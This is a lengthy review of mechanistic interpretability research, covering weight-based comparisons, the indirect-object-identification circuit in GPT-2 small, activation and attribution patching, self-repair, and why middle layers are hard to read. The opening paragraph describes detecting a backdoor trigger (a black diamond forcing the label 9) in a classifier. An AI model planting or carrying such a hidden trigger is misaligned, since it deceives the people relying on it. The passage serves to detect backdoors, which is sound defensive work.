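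Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a house-number classifier with a backdoor that made it label any image stamped with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on normal images barely separated the network's versions before and after the backdoor was added, with a gap in average similarity of 0.09. Their measure gave a gap of 0.24, and 0.43 when restricted to the output for 9. It needed no image with a diamond, which is an advantage over testing, but it did need an earlier version of the network for comparison. It also showed that something about 9 had changed, but not what. They also applied the measure to a two-layer, attention-only language model. As a next step, they propose comparing individual paths, perhaps with bilinear MLP layers included.

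Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained language models of about 500 million weights and found that the version with bilinear layers and polynomial attention needed about 4% more training data than a standard design to reach the same error. Allowing for differences in speed and size, he estimates that the true figure is between 15% worse and 10% better. His smaller models did much worse, though he blames settings tuned for ordinary attention. With a gap of that size, the design might suit uses where reliability matters more than cost. It doesn't help explain the models already in use, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, ranks interpretability among the least developed areas it covers.

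### Dividing the weights of an ordinary model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, kept the ordinary architecture and split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. An optimizer adjusts the pieces so that any given input needs as few of them as possible, and so that removing the unneeded ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, doesn't change the output much. During training, an adversary searches for the removals that change the output most. This is meant to prevent pieces that give the right output only because their errors cancel.

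The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. It divided the attention and MLP layers in the same way, whereas transcoders, which are sparser imitations of MLP layers, don't carry over easily to attention. In one attention layer, a piece of the query matrix and a piece of the key matrix together detected "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers also used what they had learned to edit by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions, with the effect they expected.

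The attention pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found typically spanned several heads, even for behaviour as basic as attending to the previous token. Path expansion gives each head its own term because the architecture divides the layer into heads, and the algebra is correct whether or not the model's computation is divided the same way. If one job is spread over four heads, the expansion splits it across four tables, and someone reading one table sees only part of the job. The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found may be better units, but finding them required both the weights and a training procedure that ran the model on large amounts of text.

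## Tracing one prediction backwards from the output

A twelve-layer model has too many paths for anyone to multiply out, but a single prediction may depend on only a few of them. Researchers therefore choose one prediction and work backwards from it, keeping only the components that affect it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the model has to pick the indirect object, "Mary", over the subject, "John".

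### Choosing what to explain

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps that studies of this kind share. First, researchers pick a behaviour, prompts that bring it out, and a number that measures it. Second, they decide how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or single neurons. Third, they repeatedly replace activations to find out which parts they can discard.

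The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts. Other words compete with the two names, so the model's answer can still be wrong when the right name beats the wrong one. The right name's average probability was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which scores the exact next token, reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

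The logit difference is still the better quantity to trace, since anything that raises both names equally cancels out, including the effect of whatever parts of the model predict that a name should come next. Some distortions remain on a single prompt. For example, Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit regardless of the sentence. Averaging over pairs of prompts in which the names swap roles removes this bias.

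### Direct logit attribution

The final residual stream is a sum of everything the components have added, and the unembedding is linear, so each logit is also a sum with one term per component. Direct logit attribution computes these terms. For a component that adds the vector c to the stream at the last position, the attribution to token w is

DLA_w(c) = u_w · c

where u_w is the row of W_U for w. For the difference between two tokens w and o, it is (u_w − u_o) · c. The model normalizes the stream before the unembedding, so researchers treat the divisor from that run as a constant.

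Suppose that the stream has two dimensions, the row for "Mary" is (2, 1) and the row for "John" is (1, −1). Four components write to the last position:

| Component | Vector added | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Head A | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Head B | (0, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| MLP layer | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
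| Total | (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Head A contributes most to the gap between the two names' scores, and head B narrows it. The embedding raises both scores by 1.5, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Ferrando and colleagues show that the same arithmetic can divide an MLP layer's contribution among its neurons, or a head's contribution among the positions it attends to.

However, the method measures only what a component adds directly to the logits. If head A attends to "Mary" only because of something an earlier head wrote, the earlier head may score zero even though the answer depends on it.

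### Swapping activations between prompts

Activation patching can detect these indirect effects. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the corresponding saved one. If this makes "Paris" more likely, that layer carried information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information is.

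The map covers only what differs between the two prompts. Both are English statements about where a landmark is, so the experiment can't find the parts of the model that handle English. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would find the parts that handle language instead.

The direction of the swap also matters. Denoising copies an activation from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one, and tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted prompt into the clean run, and tests whether the model can still produce the answer without the original activation. The two tests can give different results. If component C needs input from both A and B, corrupting A alone breaks C, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either input is enough for C, restoring A alone works, but corrupting A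 alone does nothing.

Nanda illustrates denoising on the IOI task, using prompts that end in "John gave the bag to" and "Mary gave the bag to". In the early layers, patching the residual stream restores the answer only at the position of the repeated name. Around layers 7 and 8, the position where patching works shifts to the final one. These results show where and when the information moves, but not what the model does with it.

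A patch normally affects every later component. Path patching restricts it to the connection between one sender and one receiver. Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered prompt, recording all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the altered prompt and every other head frozen at its original output. Save the input that the receiver now gets.
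3. Run the original prompt once more, giving the receiver the saved input and letting everything after it respond normally.

The drop in logit difference measures how much that connection matters. The altered prompts in this study had three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and neither answer was better.

### From the answer back to the repeated name

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and looked for the heads that affect them directly from the final position. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. These heads, which the researchers called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy what they attend to. To check the copying, the researchers passed names through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the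 time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

This explains how "Mary" reaches the output, but not why the heads attend to it rather than to "John". Where a head attends depends on its queries and keys. "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before any name has been repeated, so its key probably contains little about the task. The researchers therefore looked at the query at the final position. They used path patching into the name movers' queries and found four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called these the S-inhibition heads, with S for subject.

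The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". To learn what information they take from it, the researchers used path patching into the heads' values, which led to four earlier heads. Two of these attend from the second "John" back to the first, and the researchers called them duplicate token heads. The other two are induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John" and depend on previous-token heads in still earlier layers. One of the duplicate token heads is in the first layer, where a head's input is little more than the input tokens, so the backward trace ends there. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys added three more heads with blurrier attention patterns.

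The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
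| Previous token | 2 | record at that token that "John" came before it |
| Backup name mover | 8 | copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The circuit leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any one except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The MLP layers therefore do something necessary that the account doesn't describe.

### A signal that isn't a word

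The S-inhibition heads are the hardest part of the circuit to read. A name mover's output points towards the unembedding row of a name, so anyone can look up what it promotes. The S-inhibition heads send something like the name "John", with the effect of "avoid this name". They also send a signal about where the first "John" is, and this position signal matters more.

Wang and colleagues separated the two by taking the S-inhibition heads' outputs from other sentences and patching them into the original. A sentence that begins "When John and Mary" and continues "John gave" has the same repeated name, but its first mention is now where "Mary" was. This reverses the position signal and keeps the name. Replacing the names with two random ones keeps the positions and makes the name irrelevant. In "When Mary and John … Mary gave", both signals are reversed. Combinations of these changes gave six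 conditions, with the following average logit differences:

| | Position signal kept | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name signal kept | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Name signal random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Name signal reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These logit differences are fairly close to 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 or −1 for the position signal and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the name signal. Reversing the position signal makes the model prefer "John" even if the name signal is correct.

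The vocabulary has no token for "the place where this name first appeared", so multiplying the signal by the unembedding would rank words without revealing what the signal means. The researchers identified the signal by its effects, using sentences that varied one property at a time. They had to guess that position might matter before they could test it, and they still didn't fully work out what the signal contains. Making the start of the sentence longer barely changed the result (3.57 against 3.56), which suggests that the signal encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than a fixed place in the text.

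The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with changed positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in their outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So the induction heads here mainly signal a position, rather than copying a token to the output, which is their usual role.

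The S-inhibition heads also show how much direct logit attribution can miss. Reversing both of their signals changes the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, yet these heads did not stand out for their direct effect on the logits.

### How the circuit did on its own tests

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name prompts. The circuit alone had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's, so it retained 87% of the performance. The averages still contain what these prompts share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name, so the test covers how the model selects between the names but not how it comes to predict a name at all.

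They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, which the model does use. Its average output came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, so matching the average output is evidently not a demanding test.

A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, both should get worse by the same amount. This was roughly true when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Every head in the circuit did contribute something when tested, though some contributed only about 1% of the original difference.

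The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When the sentence "Mary had a good day" was added in the middle of the prompt, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" in the same place had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

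### Heads that push against the answer

Two heads in the circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the correct name. A researcher who looks only for components that raise it would leave them out. Including them requires explaining why training produced heads that seem to make the model worse.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary text and found that it usually improves the prediction. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering its logit makes "war" more likely. On IOI prompts, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so the head suppresses the right answer.

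They also checked this in the weights, using the token-by-token tables from the previous section with the first MLP layer added to the embedding. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. In the attention table, they used unembedding rows as queries to represent the model's prediction so far, and for 95.7% of tokens, the strongest match for a predicted token was the same token in the text. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the output remained. This head is unusually easy to analyze this way because it reads a nearly finished prediction and acts mostly on the logits directly.

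### Components that take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they removed all three known ones at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying "Mary" instead. This is called self-repair, and it can make an important component look nearly useless when a researcher removes it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing how much a head directly adds to the correct logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 directly, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, mostly in later layers. It was rarely complete, and for the same head it could range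 from negligible on one token to so large on another that removing the head improved the prediction.

Part of the effect comes from normalization. Removing a head's output usually makes the final vector shorter, so dividing by its size enlarges what remains. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head scales up everything else by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the drop is 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

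Another part of the self-repair comes from components that were cancelling the removed head's output. If a copying head is removed, a copy-suppressing head has nothing left to suppress, and McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on IOI prompts to this. Some backup heads may also respond to the same cue as the name movers, but normally contribute little because the name has already been copied. Rushing and Nanda found some evidence for this but call it speculative, and they note that induction heads don't seem to have backups.

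Tracing can still be useful despite these problems. A researcher usually only needs to know whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components tend to matter far more than the rest. Even if later layers compensate for 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% is usually visible. It also helps to patch in activations from realistic prompts instead of setting them to zero, and to hold the normalization fixed. But a component of middling importance can still be wrongly included or left out.

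### Automating the search

Tracing the IOI circuit by hand took a lot of work. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC, which treats the model as a graph whose edges connect components and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the value passing along the edge with the value from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output distribution by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the edge. The edges that remain at the end form the circuit.

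They tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small favours endings above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable on two small transformers compiled from known programs. It did badly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but recovered one of the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. ACDC also returns only a list of edges. It would connect the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, but it wouldn't show that the signal between them is about position.

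Testing every edge requires a very large number of runs. Nanda's attribution patching replaces the experiment with an estimate:

effect of patching a ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · g

Here g is the gradient, which measures how much the logit difference would change with a tiny change to the activation a in the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every activation at once. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than separately patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

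The estimate assumes that the effect grows linearly, which can be badly wrong. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron receives −1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean one. At −1 the neuron is off and its gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, even though the real patch would turn the neuron on. Nanda finds the approximation decent for small pieces such as head outputs but poor for the whole residual stream. He recommends using it to generate hypotheses, then checking them with real patches.

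Later versions reduced these errors. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges and recovered known circuits better than ACDC did, with a fraction of the computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two situations in which the estimate misses important components and proposed a fix for each. Ferrando and colleagues describe another variant, which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean values. In the ReLU example, most of those points would lie where the neuron is on.

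By late 2026 researchers were also searching for circuits in two newer ways, both covered in a survey by Barez and colleagues. Some look among sparse features in a replacement model instead of among heads and layers, and others hand the investigation to AI agents. The IOI circuit is too famous to be a good test of these agents, because an agent that names the right heads may simply have remembered them. A fair test needs a circuit that nobody has published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit by citing the literature. The answer credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and most of his colleagues were at Redwood Research. It also lists 5.8 as a standard induction head, but the original study found it to be one of the blurry ones.

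### When the answer is there but doesn't come out

Researchers can also trace a wrong answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights to count letters, using prompts like "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". On 10,000 prompts, split equally among the answers 1, 2 and 3, most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models usually answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

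The correct count was nevertheless present inside the models. Datta and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors. On words they hadn't seen in training, the probes recovered the count at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model's answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information was lost between the two positions.

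To see what happened to the rest, the researchers applied the unembedding to intermediate states, a technique called the logit lens. The wrong answer gained most of its lead in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final attention heads widened the lead by about 9 percentage points, the final MLP layer widened it by about 8, and the MLP layer before them added another 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect came from the final MLP layer. Activation patching showed small contributions scattered over many layers, with no head dedicated to carrying the count forward.

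Datta and colleagues conclude that late components suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed. The evidence for the late shift is good, but "suppress" may be too strong. They applied the lens only to runs that ended in a wrong answer, so the wrong answer had to become the top prediction at some layer. A successful probe shows that the count can be extracted, but not that the model would have used it. The count may never have reached the output in a usable form, and the last layers may have supplied a default such as "1". Either way, someone who traced only the largest contributions to the answer would find the late layers and could easily miss the count.

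### One token, one kind of prompt

A successful trace explains one choice between tokens on one family of prompts. For IOI, the choice is between two single-token names in sentences from 15 templates. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results don't show how the model behaves on other prompts. The account doesn't cover even the sentence with the second "Mary", because the S-inhibition heads then attend to that name as well, and Wang and colleagues couldn't fully explain what follows. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, they found that some heads with a direct effect on the answer didn't attend to either name.

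Language models now write answers thousands of tokens long and carry out tasks over many steps. Each token is a separate prediction, and few have an obvious wrong alternative to subtract. Suppose an AI agent deletes a file it should have kept. A trace might explain why it wrote the delete command rather than the copy command. But the reason may be a plan the agent wrote 2,000 tokens earlier, and the trace would lead back to that text as an input. To explain the plan, a researcher would have to start a new trace from the plan's own tokens, and the agent may not have made the decision at any single token.

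## Why the middle is harder

In the IOI circuit, the signal that was hardest to read passes from layers 7 and 8 to layers 9 and 10 of a twelve-layer model, some distance from both the tokens and the logits. Four arguments suggest that signals in the middle should be hard to read. People often conflate these arguments, but they rest on different evidence, and one applies about as well to the whole network as to its middle.

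### Distance from known meaning

In a model with one layer, a researcher can check every neuron from both its inputs and its outputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, describe a neuron that fires on base64, an encoding that turns data into random-looking letters and digits. They guessed its role from the texts that activate it, then multiplied its output weights by the unembedding. The neuron raises the logits of fragments in mixed upper and lower case and lowers those of common English words, as a base64 neuron should.

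A neuron in layer 25 of a 50-layer model is harder to check from either end. Twenty-four layers have added to its input, and most of its effect on the logits may pass through the 25 layers after it. Someone working inward from the inputs or outputs has to describe each layer in terms of the layers already described, so mistakes can accumulate. If each description kept 95% of the relevant information, and the losses were independent, about 28% would remain after 25 layers.

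This kind of derivation works to some extent close to the input. The first layers join word fragments into words, a process that *Softmax Linear Units* named "detokenization". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) explains parts of this process from the weights alone.

The best objection is that a transformer layer doesn't depend only on the one before it. Every layer reads a sum that still includes the embedding and writes to the same stream that the unembedding reads, so a mistake in explaining layer 10 needn't spoil the explanation of layer 20. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, except after some changes at the ends. Deleting the first layer ruined every model, and swapping the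 last two ruined the Pythia models. If each layer depended strictly on the one before, removing a middle layer should have been just as bad.

So the 28% figure is too pessimistic. But robustness to deletion doesn't restore the two-sided check, and it also makes the middle harder to interpret, because it's difficult to identify what a layer does when the model still works without it. Being close to the input or output doesn't guarantee success either. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2022 that, despite significant effort, they had made very little progress on the first MLP layer of any ordinary model.

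### A crowded stream

The residual stream has a fixed width, while the number of components using it grows with depth. An MLP layer typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have therefore written to the stream, and another 100 per dimension will read from it. Elhage and colleagues (2021) call the stream a bottleneck activation for this reason and expect it to be unusually hard to interpret.

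More generally, at layer l of a model with L layers, 4l neurons per dimension have written and 4(L − l) will read. The first number is largest at the end of the model and the second at the start. It is their product, a rough measure of how many writer–reader pairs share the stream, that peaks halfway:

| Layer (of 50) | Neurons per dimension that have written | Neurons per dimension yet to read | Product |
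|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 180 | 3,600 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 45 | 180 | 20 | 3,600 |

GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and the product at its halfway point is only 24 × 24 = 576, so studying small models makes the problem look smaller than it is in large ones.

Models also seem to have to free up space. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so these neurons may erase what they read. Some attention heads seem to do the same at their own position. If a model clears and reuses directions, a direction's label may be right at layer 10 but wrong at layer 30.

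However, the argument for a bottleneck rests on arithmetic, not on a measurement of how readable the middle is. The number of neurons is a poor estimate of how much space the model needs, because most features are inactive on any given token and superposition lets inactive features share dimensions with little interference. Token embeddings and unembeddings also mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other information.

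A researcher can also bypass the residual stream by multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one. The resulting "virtual weights" connect the two layers directly, however crowded the stream is. Elhage and colleagues recommend this partly because of the bottleneck. But with 3,072 neurons per layer, each pair of layers has 9.4 million virtual weights, many of them between neurons that nobody can yet interpret.

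*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found a "compression valley" halfway through models trained to predict the next token, where the vectors for a prompt's tokens spread over fewer directions than they do earlier or later. This looks like the bottleneck but is probably a separate effect, because it concerns how much the tokens of one prompt differ from each other rather than how many features have to share limited space across all prompts. A model could have either without the other.

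### Nonlinear layers and overlapping features

Path expansion stops at MLP layers because they are nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2022 that to understand a model with MLP layers, researchers have to find out what those layers' activations encode.

Superposition makes this much worse. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a is 1 if the text is about cooking and b is 1 if the text is in Portuguese. Neither feature activates the neuron alone, but together they give 1. The effect of "cooking" on this neuron then depends on the language, even if the two features share the neuron only because the model has too few neurons to separate them. One such neuron is manageable, but *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that readable features are typically combinations of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.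 Including all of those neurons makes the circuit too large to understand, and simplifying it by looking at a single input may not show how the features interact on other inputs.

This is probably the most serious of the four obstacles, but it also affects the first MLP layer, which is nonlinear and holds overlapping features too. The first layer's inputs are easier to interpret because they are still close to the tokens, and the last layer's outputs are easier because they go straight to the logits. A middle layer has overlapping features in both its inputs and its outputs.

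How hard the middle is to interpret also depends partly on the model's design. Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual activation function with SoLU, defined as x · softmax(x). Large values suppress small ones, so that (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), which makes the model more likely to give a feature its own neuron. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which kind of model it came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible explanation for about 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with 35% of ordinary ones. In a 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42% with SoLU.

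The researchers later became more pessimistic about this test because it used only the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. They also suspect that SoLU hides some features by shrinking them, and that a normalization step then enlarges them again. So SoLU may have made part of each layer easier to read and the rest harder.

### Content that no token names

The middle layers may also represent things that no token in the vocabulary stands for. In their larger SoLU models, Elhage and colleagues found a middle-layer neuron that fires on numbers only when they are counts of people. It fires on both numerals and number words, so no single token corresponds to it. The position signal in the IOI circuit also had no corresponding token.

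If much of the middle is like this, reading it through the unembedding will return words that are at best related to the content. But a phrase can still describe content that no single token matches. "A number of people" describes the neuron well, and the researchers found that description by looking at examples. So this argument counts against reading the middle by looking things up in the vocabulary. It would count against other methods too if no phrase fitted the content, but phrases do fit these neurons.

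### Do layers divide the work?

The argument about missing tokens assumes that the middle of a model does a different kind of work from its ends. Researchers were studying which layers of language models capture grammar and meaning in 2019, and the SoLU study later added examples from single neurons. Early neurons often joined tokens into words, such as one that fired on "ing" when it completed "Trend|ing". Others separated the uses of a single token: three different neurons fired on "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of them fired on the English word. Late neurons often turned words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", which helps to spell out "st|rag|glers". The neurons in between tended to represent more abstract ideas, such as any clause describing music. Elhage and colleagues chose these examples informally and call their account "very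 preliminary".

In 2024, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, followed the prediction through the layers of Llama-2, a family of models trained mostly on English. They gave the models tasks such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese, and applied the logit lens at every layer. In the largest model, with 80 layers, they found three phases:

1. Up to layer 40, the lens shows no clear prediction. The entropy, which measures how undecided the prediction is, is about 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.
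2. From layer 41 to 70, entropy falls to 1–2 bits and the favourite is usually the English word, "flower".
3. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word overtakes it.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent a concept that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones because of the training data. They prefer this to the reading that the model translates into English and then into Chinese. Their argument is based on token energy, the average squared cosine between an internal state and the rows of the unembedding, divided by the same average among the rows themselves. If it is low, most of the state points in directions that hardly affect the logits. The square root of the token energy stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so even while the lens returned "flower", most of the state was about something other than the next token. These measurements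 fit their explanation, though they concede that they know little about how the concept space is structured, and the tasks were very simple.

Lad and colleagues divide the layers into four stages instead of three. In the first layers, attention heads concentrate on the previous five tokens, as joining fragments would require. In the next stage, the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction, although earlier studies found that probes for facts such as places and dates improve quickly there. Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about halfway, and in the last layers they are outnumbered by neurons that suppress tokens. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and the stages describe averages over many tokens, not the course of any one prediction.

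| | Near the input | In the middle | Near the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues (2022) | join tokens into words | represent abstract ideas | turn words back into tokens |
| Wendler and colleagues | no clear prediction | right concept, usually in English | right word in the target language |
| Lad and colleagues | combine nearby tokens | build features, then start to predict | sharpen the prediction |

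The early stage has the best causal evidence. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) takes words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token and splits them in two. The model recovers "poor" from "po|or" but mostly fails to recover "error" from "err|or". The second fragment is the same in both, so any difference must come from what attention brings over from the first. Copying the second layer's attention output at "or" from a successful word into a failed one moved the final state an average of 53% of the way towards the successful word. An MLP layer then combined this signal with the second fragment. Across twelve models, the process took place within the first 6–30% of the layers. The method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it isn't certain that words that are always split work the same way.

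### Newer models, and some exceptions

Studies of more recent models mostly find that steps happen in a consistent order, but not always at the same depth. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) found the same sequence of steps on maths problems in Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B. The first step, which strips away the story around the problem, was complete after about 27% of the layers in the Llama and Gemma models but took 48% in Qwen. The final calculation occupied half of the Llama model's layers and less than a quarter of the layers in each of the others. A finding about layer 40 of an 80-layer model may therefore not apply to the halfway point of another model.

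*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that features in Gemma-3-4B mostly describe the text so far up to layers 15–17. After that, the number of features specific to the next word rises from about 1,500 to 3,500 by layer 24. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) describes "concept layers" in the middle of models that write code, where the representation depends on the algorithm but little on the programming language.

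*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) makes the broadest claim, reporting a "sandwich" in all 30 models it mapped, in which neurons for languages dominate the outer layers, neurons for topics come next, and neurons for abstract patterns, such as the tipping point, are in the centre. Nordfors silenced the roughly 4% of neurons in Qwen3.8-27B that he associates with tipping points, then asked the model about a text on collapsing ecosystems. The model no longer named the pattern but still gave ecology as the subject. It also called the text nonsense, which suggests that the silencing did more damage than removing one idea. Nordfors doesn't describe how he built the maps, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

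Gemma models are a recurring exception. In the Gemma 4 models, which also take in images and audio, Nordfors found the sandwich only in the first layers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) finds a distinct and important middle stage in several models, but in Gemma that stage's work seems to be spread over several regions.

Abstract content doesn't always peak in the middle layers. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) steered Gemma 3 by pushing its internal states along chosen directions to change its behavior. Steering worked best in intermediate layers for emotions in images, but near the end of the model for abstract concepts.

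*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that early layers already favour common tokens, as a kind of statistical guess that later layers revise. Early layers therefore do more than interpret the input. This finding can hold even if the early prediction is nearly flat, as in Llama-2, because a common token can rank first with a tiny probability.

### When people judge the units

If depth made units unreadable, people should do worse at interpreting units from the middle. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how well people could interpret 767 units from nine image models. For each unit, participants saw pictures that activate it strongly and pictures that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. With natural photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of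 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In most of the models, a layer's position did not correlate substantially with how well people did. The correlation was strong in only two models, both trained on 400 million images with a method called CLIP. The researchers suggest that training on so much data may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder.

This is evidence against the idea that units become steadily more obscure with depth, but it leaves gaps about the middle. The researchers used a rank correlation, which detects a steady rise or fall. If units were clear at both ends and obscure in between, the correlation could still be near zero. They also left out the first convolution layers because people can interpret those directly from their weights, which is the advantage that an endpoint is supposed to give. The 80% figure also overstates how well people understood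 the units, because performance dropped sharply when the new pictures came from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the extremes. So people had learned to recognise the pictures that activate each unit most strongly, but not how the unit behaves in general.

### Hard to derive, but not empty

Other evidence suggests that the middle layers of language models contain a lot of usable information. Skean and colleagues tested the internal vectors from every layer of several kinds of model on 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the halfway point.

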